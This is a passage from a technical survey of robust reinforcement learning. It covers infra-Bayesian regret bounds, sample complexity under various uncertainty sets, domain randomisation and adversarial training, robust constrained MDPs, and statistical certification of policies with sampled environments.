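An agent in the physical world cannot list every environment it might face, and an exact description of any one of them would be too large to use. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for this problem, replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) analyses a version in which a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a household robot could have narrow sets for how objects move and wide ones for how people behave.

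A hypothesis is true if the environment's behaviour always stays within its sets. At least one hypothesis must be true, and several can be, but the environment need not itself be one of the hypotheses. Let $m_M$ be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew only that hypothesis $M$ was true. Appel and Kosoy define regret as the agent's shortfall from $T\,m_M$ over $T$ rounds, in the worst environment that fits $M$. This standard is less demanding than Wang and Si's, which compares the agent with one that knows the exact kernel. If an agent has low regret on every hypothesis, its expected reward per round is close to or above the largest $m_M$ among the true hypotheses.

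Their algorithm repeatedly predicts the outcomes of each action and then chooses actions that either earn well or help tell hypotheses apart. The main theorem bounds its regret on every true hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T)\ \le\ 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\beta$ bounds the predictions' total error, measured by how far they fall outside the sets of a true hypothesis, and $\alpha$ bounds how much they overstate the rewards. Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The decision-estimation coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ measures the loss that remains because the agent cannot rule out hypotheses within roughly $\varepsilon$ of the predictions.

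For a finite list of $N$ hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, a second theorem gives predictions with $\beta\le\ln(2N/\delta)$ and $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt T$. The method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the predictions differ from it, and one extra bettor profits if the predictions are too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep winning and the errors must stay small.

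Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which the agent acts for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,T},$$

so the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The result requires a limit on the rewards in an episode, and a true hypothesis with a separate set of distributions for every state, action and time step. The environment may choose from these sets anew at each step, so this is the changing, rectangular adversary described earlier. An error that persists or that couples states still satisfies such a hypothesis, but the guarantee ignores the coupling.

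Traps are a problem for this theory too, because the bound assumes that every episode starts afresh, so that a crash can ruin only the episode in which it happens. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

### A first test of an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems whose state does not change. The agent can average over some uncertainties and take the worst case over others. Its update rule addresses the time inconsistency described earlier. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the outcomes that did not happen, but the infra-Bayesian rule keeps their expected reward as a constant in the calculation,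 so the worst case after the observation remains consistent with the original plan.

In the main learning experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms without knowing which was which. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, and the other with probability 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a catastrophe with a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used the worst case across safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for each. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest estimated value.

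| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. Its caution led to high regret in safe worlds, with a median of 39.6. Each choice of the worse arm there lowers expected reward by 0.4, so the median regret equals 99 such choices.

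Every agent had both the safe and the risky world among its hypotheses, so the experiment tests wrong probabilities rather than missing hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended their agent to problems with several states, where it could face the kinds of misspecified dynamics that robust MDPs describe.

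## Robust training with limited data and neural networks

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires the nominal transition probabilities. A physics simulator only returns a next state for a given state and action, so an agent has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Theorists have worked out how many samples robust planning needs for small problems. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no number of samples would fill a table of transition probabilities. Engineers train neural networks instead and give up most of the guarantees.

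### How many samples robust planning needs

The usual analysis assumes a generative model, a simulator that the algorithm can query at any state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs and uses the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel. It then puts an uncertainty set of a chosen radius $\sigma$ around this kernel and solves the robust problem. Sample complexity is the total number of draws needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust return is within $\epsilon$ of the best from every starting state. Because every draw comes from the simulator, the radius must be set from measurements of the real system or by judgement.

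The table gives the main results for discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors and hold for small $\epsilon$. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

| Uncertainty set | Samples that are enough | Has anyone proved that fewer will not do? |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | Yes |
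| Total variation balls, sa-rectangular | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\epsilon^2}$ | Yes |
| Chi-square balls, sa-rectangular | $\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | Yes, for $\sigma$ near 1 |
| $L_p$ balls, s-rectangular | No more than for total variation balls | Yes, for the $L_\infty$ norm |
| KL balls, s-rectangular | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4p_{\min}\epsilon^2}$ | Only for the dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$ |

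Early bounds suggested that robust training needs more samples than ordinary training. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtained a sample bound of about $S^2A/(\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ for sa-rectangular sets of radius $\sigma$, and generally larger bounds for s-rectangular sets. The sa-rectangular bound grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, although a set of radius zero contains only the nominal model and should need no more samples than ordinary learning.

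Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settled the question for total variation balls, where robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it needs about a tenth as many. The saving arises because the adversary can always move a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest robust values of any state, then

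$$M\le1+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)M+\sigma m\big],\qquad\text{and so}\qquad M-m\le\frac1\sigma.$$

The adversary reduces the largest possible difference between values from almost 100 to at most 10, so estimating their averages takes fewer samples. However, this reduction depends on an implausibly powerful adversary that can send the process to the worst state from any other state. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the set grows to include every possible kernel, so there is nothing left to learn about the dynamics.

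Chi-square balls can have the opposite effect. At a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, which is 100 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$. This is because a chi-square ball lets the adversary greatly raise the probability of rare events. If a machine breaks with nominal probability $p$, a ball of radius 1 allows a breakdown probability of up to $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.033 when $p=0.001$ and 0.047 when $p=0.002$. Estimating $p$ as 0.002 instead of 0.001 therefore raises the worst-case probability by 0.014, compared with only 0.001 for a total variation ball. The agent needs many samples to estimate $p$ precisely enough.

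For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may randomise, so the algorithm has many more policies to choose from. Clavier, Shi and colleagues prove in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms* that, for norm balls, this does not increase the number of samples needed. In their comparison, the adversary's budget in each state grows with the number of actions. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the adversary can use the whole budget on that action, and the bound on samples then falls further for the same reason as with total variation balls.

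Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the quadratic dependence on $S$ and $A$ for KL balls, but their bound includes a factor of $1/p_{\min}$. If the rarest transition has probability 0.001, this factor is 1,000. They motivate s-rectangular sets with a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. An sa-rectangular adversary could make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, which is unrealistic because customers don't see the order. The sets in their theorem limit this only loosely, because the actions in a state share an error budget but can have different demand distributions. Even a set that required the same demand distribution for every action in a state would let demand depend on how much stock the shop already has. If demand doesn't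 depend on stock, errors in different states are linked, and none of the bounds in the table covers that case exactly.

### The 2026 results for average reward

When the aim is the long-run average reward per step, there is no discount factor to set the horizon, so the bias span is used instead. This is how much more total reward an optimal agent collects if it starts in the best state instead of the worst. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 when run fast, the best average is 8.57 per step, and a broken machine takes four steps to repair on average. Starting with a broken machine therefore reduces the total reward by $4\times8.57=34.3$, or 2.86 if we scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

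Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, write $H_0$ for the span in the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ for the span in the robust one. They consider sa-rectangular total variation sets whose radii are at most $\sigma$, and assume that under every policy and kernel the process settles into a single group of states. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient is

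$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}&\text{if }\epsilon\text{ is above roughly }\sigma H_0,\\[2pt]\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2&\text{if }\epsilon\text{ is below it.}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary learning needs $SAH_0/\epsilon^2$ samples. In the first case, this is already enough for the robust problem, because some optimal policy for the nominal model has a worst-case average reward at most $\sigma H_0$ below its nominal average reward. For the machine with $\sigma=0.01$, that loss is at most 0.029, where the highest reward is 1. If the robust span is smaller than the nominal span, planning directly for the robust problem takes even fewer samples.

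In the second case, robust training can require much more data. If both spans are 100 and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives $100+1{,}000$, which is eleven times the ordinary requirement. This is compatible with the result of Shi and colleagues because they give every state-action pair the same radius, whereas Yang, Chen and Chi allow smaller radii for some pairs. If the radius were 0.1 everywhere, the argument above would limit the robust span to 10, and the extra term could not exceed the span itself. Robust learning therefore seems to need little extra data when every pair has the same radius, but it can need much more once an engineer narrows the set for the transitions that the simulator gets right.

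An engineer rarely knows either span in advance. A second algorithm from Yang, Chen and Chi tries discount factors of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and computes one ordinary and one robust policy for each. It then uses the data to calculate a lower confidence bound on every policy's robust average reward and returns the policy with the highest bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs no more samples than an algorithm that knows the spans.

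*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) extends the theory to s-rectangular sets and to KL and Wasserstein balls, and assumes weak communication instead of the single-group assumption. Its bound on the number of samples needed to learn a policy is $SAH_\sigma^2/(p_{\min}^2\epsilon^2)$. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ multiplies the bound by 10,000. The bound from Yang, Chen and Chi does not include this factor, so the factor is not always necessary.

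All these bounds are proportional to $SA$. For a simulator with a million states, ten actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the formula for ordinary discounted learning gives ten trillion samples, and the one for total variation balls with $\sigma=0.1$ gives one trillion.

### States that training never visits

A learner with a generative model can sample transitions from any state, but an agent that learns by trial and error sees only the states its own actions lead to. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-state example to prove that this restriction can make robust learning impossible.

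An agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad state. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the process never leaves in the training environment. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent does not know which action is better. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius 0.1, so in the worst environment the agent falls into the bad state with probability 0.1 at each step. Choosing the wrong action there lowers its expected reward by $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ per episode. However long the agent trains, it never tries either action in the bad state, so in one of the two possible environments it loses at least 0.04 per episode on average. It hardly helps if the bad state is reachable but extremely rare in training, because the agent then needs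 an enormous number of episodes to see it.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if some state has a robust value of zero, commonly a crash after which the agent can earn nothing more. The worst-case kernel then moves probability to that state, where the agent's choices make no difference, so it doesn't matter if training never visited it. In the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 2 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the worst case over a total variation ball of radius 0.1 was 6.4. We can get the same number without considering any unseen state by letting the adversary multiply each nominal probability by at most $1/0.9$, which lowers the expected value to 7.11, and then multiplying that value by 0.9.

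Their algorithm estimates the kernel from counts and adds a bonus to the robust value of actions it has rarely tried. In each episode it follows the policy that looks best with these bonuses. With episodes of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of

$$\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. But the assumption excludes many of the cases where robustness matters most. A robot that stumbles can still recover if it has learned how, so its value after a stumble is not zero, and a simulator in which it never stumbles cannot teach it. An engineer who can reset the simulator should start some episodes in such states. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies the same kind of online learning without a table of values.

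### Domain randomisation

A neural network can estimate values and choose actions in states it has never seen, because it generalises from similar ones. But searching over all the kernels in a set at every update is impractical, so most robust training methods instead change the experience the network learns from.

In domain randomisation, the engineer chooses ranges for the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as mass and friction, and a probability distribution over them. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws one set of values $\theta$ and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent acts in this simulator, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average return,

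$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R(\pi,P^{\theta})\big].$$

The implied uncertainty set contains the kernel $P^\theta$ for every $\theta$ in the chosen ranges. It couples all states because one friction value applies to every step of the episode. Drawing a new value at every step would remove the coupling but also the uncertainty, since the agent would face a single kernel, the average of all of them. For example, suppose the machine's breakdown probability is 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chances. Always running it fast returns 40 on average if each episode keeps its value, but 37.5 if every step draws a new one, because the machine then breaks with probability 0.3.

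Domain randomisation does not guarantee a minimum return. In the earlier example where one machine in ten is fragile, a memoryless policy trained for average return runs them all fast, although running them slowly has the higher robust return. The Bellman equation over the original states also no longer holds, because past transitions carry information about $\theta$, which a recurrent policy can use.

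Even so, randomisation can guarantee more than explicitly optimising the worst case over a rectangular set. In the earlier choice between sending the drone to the oil platform and sending the boat, suppose that training draws the wind or the haze uniformly from its full range.

| Unknown condition | Method | Choice | Average return | Robust return over the coupled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Domain randomisation | Drone | 0.477 | 0.45 |
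| Wind | Worst case over the rectangular extension | Boat | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Haze | Domain randomisation | Drone | 0.503 | 0.25 |
| Haze | Worst case over the rectangular extension | Boat | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With wind, randomisation has a better average and a better worst case than the worst-case planner, because it never trains on a headwind in both directions. With haze, randomisation takes a risk that the worst-case planner avoids.

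### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second network trained to make the agent fail. The engineer first limits the adversary's actions, for instance to pushing a robot with at most five newtons of force. The agent trains for a while against the current adversary, then the engineer freezes the agent and trains the adversary on the same rewards with their signs reversed. The two phases alternate until neither network improves much.

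The implied uncertainty set depends on when the adversary acts. If the adversary picks a new push at every step after seeing the state, the set is s-rectangular, or sa-rectangular if it also sees the agent's action. A single network that controls all the pushes may be unable to represent every combination, but this limit comes from the network's design rather than from an assumption about the environment. If the adversary instead picks one mass or friction value for the whole episode, the set couples all states, as in domain randomisation.

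Unlike the exact methods for small rectangular problems, a neural adversary may miss the worst case, which makes the agent's measured return higher than its robust return. Suppose the adversary is allowed to raise the machine's breakdown probability to 0.5, but its training stalls at 0.2. Fast running then appears to return 42.9, more than the 40 from slow running, but its robust return is 30. Training may also never converge, because the agent and the adversary can cycle through the same responses to each other, as in the earlier example of the two fast settings.

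Adversarial training does have one advantage over training in the nominal simulator. In the two-state example, an adversary that can push the agent into the bad state lets the agent try both actions there. Domain randomisation has the same benefit if some of the sampled simulators lead to that state often enough.

### Resampling towards bad outcomes

A third approach keeps the original simulator but changes which of its outcomes the agent experiences. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, call their version EWoK, for "estimating the worst kernel". They start from a formula for the worst distribution in a KL ball,

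$$P^*(s'\mid s,a)=\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{v(s')-\omega}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $v$ is the robust value function, and $\omega$ and $\kappa$ are numbers that depend on the radius of the ball. The worst kernel makes next states with values below $\omega$ more likely and the others less likely.

To imitate this kernel, the simulator runs the same action from the same state $N$ times. The algorithm estimates the value of each resulting state with a neural network and picks one as the next state, with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s')/\kappa}$. Any standard learning algorithm then trains on this transition as it would on any other. For the three next states worth 10, 2 and 0, setting $\kappa=10$ changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19 when $N$ is large. The expected value falls from 7.4 to 5.6.

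The theory behind the formula assumes an sa-rectangular set, which does not couple states. If the values are exact and each state-action pair has its own correct $\omega$ and $\kappa$, each round of updating multiplies the bound on the error in the robust values by $\gamma$. But EWoK uses the same $\kappa$ everywhere, so the radius varies between states. In the example it is 0.095, but if the three states were worth 10, 9.2 and 9, it would be about 0.0008. The engineer therefore does not know in advance which set the policy is meant to withstand. The values also come from an imperfect network, whose errors can steer the resampling towards states that are not actually bad.

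Resampling cannot produce an outcome that the simulator did not return. A bad outcome with probability 0.01 is missing from ten draws 90 per cent of the time, and in a deterministic simulator all the draws are the same, so the method has no effect. Resampling also does not solve the problem of unvisited states.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Wang, Gadot and colleagues first tried EWoK on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Under the best policy for the nominal model, the agent walks along the edge. With EWoK, the agent learned to stay away from the edge, much as it would under the exact robust policy, which the researchers could compute because the grid is small.

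They then tested EWoK on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with two standard learning algorithms (Double DQN and PPO). They added random noise to the state after each step, trained at one noise level and tested at others. When the test noise differed from the training level, EWoK did better than both the unmodified algorithms and domain randomisation, even though domain randomisation used more information about the test conditions by training at various noise levels.

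Three further tasks required a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. These tasks added noise to the agent's actions, and the tests shifted the average of this noise away from zero. EWoK lost less performance than the unmodified algorithms as the shift grew, but in the running task it earned less reward when there was no shift. A constant shift affects every state in the same way, so these errors are coupled, and they need not fit within a KL ball. The results suggest that training against a rectangular set can also help with coupled errors, although the theory does not guarantee it.

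One method's success on a few tasks is weak evidence for choosing between domain randomisation and worst-case training. Figure used domain randomisation to train a walking policy that it transferred to ten humanoid robots, but in comparisons by Wibowo and colleagues, no method was best for every kind of change. Benchmarks such as *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provide a common framework for testing robust methods. However, the lowest score in such a test is only an upper bound on the robust return, because an untested disturbance may be worse.

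## What a worst-case guarantee establishes about safety

An engineer can conclude from a high robust return that an agent is safe only after also showing that the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set, that the model's states distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones, that the reward penalises the harm, and that a high average return is enough for safety.

### Kernels, states and rewards outside the guarantee

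Suppose a delivery drone can fly straight over a busy square or take a detour. The uncertainty set allows any crash probability up to 0.001 per trip over the square. If ice forms on the propellers and raises the true probability to 0.02, the true kernel lies outside the set and the guarantee does not apply. If the planner calibrated the set from data gathered in deployment conditions, they can bound the probability that the true kernel lies outside it, for example at 5 per cent. They have no such bound if they chose the set by judgement or shrank it to get a less cautious policy.

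Widening the uncertainty set does not correct a badly written reward or add relevant states that the model lacks. If a single crash state covers both hitting an empty roof and hitting a pedestrian, the two outcomes receive the same reward under every kernel, and the planner has no basis for preferring the roof.

### How a good average can hide rare disasters

Now suppose that the set, the states and the reward are all as intended. A successful flight over the square is worth 100 and a crash is worth $-1{,}000$. The detour is always safe and is worth 95. The worst expected return over the square is

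$$0.999\times100+0.001\times(-1{,}000)=98.9,$$

so the robust planner flies over the square. In 10,000 trips, a fleet could expect up to ten crashes. The planner would choose the detour only if a crash were worth less than $-4{,}900$.

A guaranteed average does put some limit on disasters when the highest possible return $M$ is known. If the expected return is at least $c$, then for any disaster level $d$ below $M$,

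$$\Pr(\text{return}\le d)\le\frac{M-c}{M-d}.$$

With $M=100$, $c=98.9$ and $d=-1{,}000$, this gives 0.001, which is exactly the worst crash probability. But a guarantee of 95 would allow crashes on up to 0.45 per cent of trips. If the designer had scored a crash as 0, the same guarantee would allow them on up to 5 per cent.

### Cost limits that hold in every environment

A designer can also take harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In a robust constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost $C$ must stay within a limit $B$ under every kernel:

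$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C(\pi,P)\le B.$$

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else has a cost, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a crash. Limiting that expected cost to 0.0001 then rules out the flight over the square, however high its reward.

When harms vary in severity, a limit on their total still permits one extreme harm in an otherwise mild run. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits the highest cost reached. In a test on a simulated running robot, the method kept the peak cost below its limit under perturbed dynamics and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. The test perturbations were smaller than those in training, so this result is little evidence of how the method handles larger ones.

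The kernel that is worst for reward need not be worst for cost. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give an example with two states, which we can think of as work and inspection. The agent earns 1 per step at work, but it must also spend enough time in inspection, where each step counts 1 towards the constraint. One action keeps it at work. The other sends it to inspection with an uncertain probability, and it returns to work one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, always choosing the second action gives:

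| Probability of reaching inspection | Discounted total at work | Discounted total in inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.16 | 1.84 |
| 0.75 | 5.97 | 4.03 |

The high probability gives the worst case for work, and the low probability gives the worst case for inspection. The policy guarantees 5.97 and 1.84, although no single environment produces both figures.

This conflict undermines the usual method for constrained MDPs, which adds the constraint to the reward with some weight and solves the combined problem. With equal weights, the sum here is 10 in every environment, so the combined problem appears to contain no uncertainty. Adding the two separate worst cases avoids that mistake, but Ma and colleagues prove that the weighted problem can still give the wrong answer. If the agent must guarantee an inspection total of 1, the best stationary policy guarantees a work total of 7.5, but the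 weighted problem gives 7.81. An agent can reach 7.81 by tossing a biased coin before the first step to choose an action and repeating that action for the whole run, but it has to remember the result.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives another example in which memory helps even though the uncertainty set is rectangular. An agent passes at random through one of two states, one giving a unit of reward and the other a unit of safety. It then chooses which unit to collect next, and it must average at least one unit of safety in the worst environment. An agent that remembers its path can always collect one of each. If the probability of the reward state is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent without memory has to choose safety 60 per cent of the time and can guarantee only 0.8 units of reward. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm adds the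 remaining safety requirement to the state, so the agent can tell the two paths apart.

Algorithms designed for robust constraints do not always satisfy them. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues compared three such algorithms on a problem in which a swimmer moves between six islands and the danger grows downstream. Only one found a policy within the cost limit. An engineer should therefore compute the finished policy's worst-case cost separately. With a rectangular uncertainty set, this is an ordinary robust evaluation, even when finding the best policy is NP-hard. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) extends the constrained problem to more general sets, including some in which one parameter affects the transitions from every state, but reports a loss of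 optimality there.

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how robust training changes the number of violations. It started from PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty on costs during training. The robust version estimates values under ten levels of disturbance and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The tests added random errors to physical parameters such as a pole's length or a quadrotor's mass. The table gives averages over 10 episodes for each of 10 random seeds.

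| Simulated task | Violations, standard training | Violations, robust training | Return, standard | Return, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 27% | 22% | 87 | 93 |
| Move the cart along a set path | 21% | 22% | 91 | 112 |
| Hold a quadrotor steady | 28% | 13% | 142 | 156 |
| Fly the quadrotor along a set path | 58% | 38% | 203 | 194 |

Robust training more than halved the violations in the steady-flight task but made no real difference in the cart-tracking task. Even the lowest violation rate, 13 per cent, is far above what most people would call safe. These rates are also averages over random disturbances, so the worst parameter values could produce more violations.

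### Percentiles, uncertain distributions and unlucky runs

Other criteria replace the worst kernel with a different kind of bad case.

| Criterion | What it protects against | Relation to the max-min objective |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | All but a chosen share of environments | Max-min over a set that holds the remaining share gives a valid level, which may be too low |
| Distributionally robust, with a new kernel at each step | Misjudging how often different conditions occur | Equals max-min over the average kernels |
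| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Unlucky runs under a known kernel | Equals a worst case over reweighted trajectories |

A percentile criterion assumes a probability distribution $\nu$ over kernels and looks for the highest level that the policy reaches in all but a share $\eta$ of them:

$$\max_{\pi,c}\ c\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{P\sim\nu}\big(R(\pi,P)\ge c\big)\ge1-\eta.$$

In the earlier example where one machine in ten is fragile, running fast scores 50 if $\eta=0.1$, because the criterion excludes the fragile tenth. If $\eta=0.05$, the criterion no longer excludes all the fragile machines, so running slowly is better, with a score of 40. Delage and Mannor studied such criteria in 2010 and found that some versions are easy to solve and others are intractable.

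A distributionally robust MDP allows for a wrong $\nu$ by letting the adversary choose it from a set of distributions. (Several papers discussed earlier use the same name for ordinary robust MDPs, in which the adversary chooses next-state distributions.) Grand-Clément analyses the case where the distribution for each state is chosen separately and a new kernel is drawn at every step without the agent seeing it. Only the average kernel then matters, so the problem reduces to an s-rectangular robust MDP. If the machine is in a fragile condition on between 5 and 15 per cent of steps, its average breakdown probability is between 0.12 and 0.16, and running it fast guarantees a return of 45.5. This guarantee does not protect the owner of a machine that is always fragile, who still gets a return of 30. If the kernel is instead drawn once and kept, the problem is intractable in general, even when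 the distribution is known and contains only two kernels.

Risk measures address bad luck within a single environment. CVaR at level $\lambda$ is the average return over the worst share $\lambda$ of runs. If the drone crashes with probability 0.001 over the square, the worst 1 per cent of flights consists of one crash for every nine successes, so the CVaR is

$$0.1\times(-1{,}000)+0.9\times100=-10.$$

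The detour's CVaR is 95, so a planner using CVaR takes the detour. An adversary who could make any outcome up to $1/\lambda=100$ times as likely would produce the same figure by raising the crash probability to 0.1. CVaR is therefore also a worst case, but one taken over whole trajectories. In a task with many steps, the adversary has one limit for the whole run, so exaggerating the risk at one step means it can exaggerate less at the next. Grand-Clément shows that the resulting uncertainty set is non-rectangular and depends on the history.

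Planners can restore dynamic programming by applying CVaR at every step, but the adversary's per-step limits on raising probabilities then multiply. With $\lambda=0.1$ and ten steps, the adversary can make a path up to ten billion times as likely, as long as its probability does not exceed 1. Applying CVaR to the whole return limits that factor to ten. Neither version protects against events that have zero probability under the nominal model. To guard against both bad luck and a wrong kernel, a planner can require a minimum CVaR under every kernel in a set.

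### Certification by sampled environments

An engineer can also test a finished policy in environments drawn at random from a distribution. Each environment is a complete kernel, including any coupling between states, so this approach does not assume rectangularity. The policy passes in an environment if it meets a stated requirement, such as an expected return of at least 40 or a crash probability below 0.0001.

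Let $q$ be the probability that the policy fails in a randomly drawn environment, which is the violation risk defined earlier. The policy passes in $n$ independent environments with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1 per cent or more, this is at most $0.99^n$. Setting the limit to 5 per cent gives

$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.99}=298.1.$$

A policy that passes in all 299 environments therefore has a failure probability below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a policy that fails in at least 1 per cent of environments would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The number 299 does not depend on how many states or uncertain parameters the model has. Certifying a failure probability below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 environments. If an engineer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, certifying the 1 per cent bound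 takes 473.

The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the policy before drawing the environments. If 1,000 candidate policies each fail in 1 per cent of environments, about 50 will pass all 299 tests by luck. To certify whichever candidate passes, the engineer needs 986 environments, the smallest $n$ for which $1{,}000\times0.99^n\le0.05$.

It also assumes that the engineer can tell exactly whether the policy passes each check. This is possible if the engineer knows the sampled kernel and can solve for the return, but a finite number of simulated runs gives only an estimate. If each check independently has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a policy that should fail, the required number of checks rises to 314.

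The certificate covers only the distribution from which the test environments were sampled. Suppose a drone's policy always fails in storms and never otherwise, and storms make up 0.5 per cent of the sampled conditions. The policy has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests, and the certificate would correctly state that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. But in a place where storms make up 20 per cent of conditions, the same policy fails 20 per cent of the time, and someone who wants the drone to crash can wait for a storm. A worst-case guarantee over a set that includes storms would rule out both problems, whereas more sampling from the original distribution would only estimate the 0.5 per cent failure rate more precisely.

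Planners can also use sampled environments to choose a policy, provided they draw fresh ones to certify it. In a worked example from 2023 course slides on the website of PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, a vehicle crosses water with an unknown current. The table gives the expected cost of three policies.

| Policy | No current | North | West | East | South | Highest cost | Highest regret |
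|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4.31 | 5 | 14.05 | 6.25 | 14.05 | 4.36 |
| Second | 11 | 9.40 | 10.89 | 11.05 | 13 | 13 | 6.75 |
| Third | 9 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 9.69 | 10.75 | 16.61 | 11.61 |

The worst-case criterion selects the second policy, which lowers the highest cost by 1.05 but costs about twice as much as the first in every condition except the east current. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best policy for the actual current, and minimising the highest regret selects the first policy. The slides also describe holding the current fixed for several steps at a time, as a compromise between a permanently fixed current and a rectangular set. This preserves some of the coupling but makes each step of the computation harder.

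### Formal verification of uncertain MDPs

Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm check whether a model satisfies a precisely stated property. The property can concern the probability of reaching certain states, of reaching a goal while avoiding other states, or of satisfying a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order in which events may happen. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that both tools already implement dynamic programming for robust MDPs.

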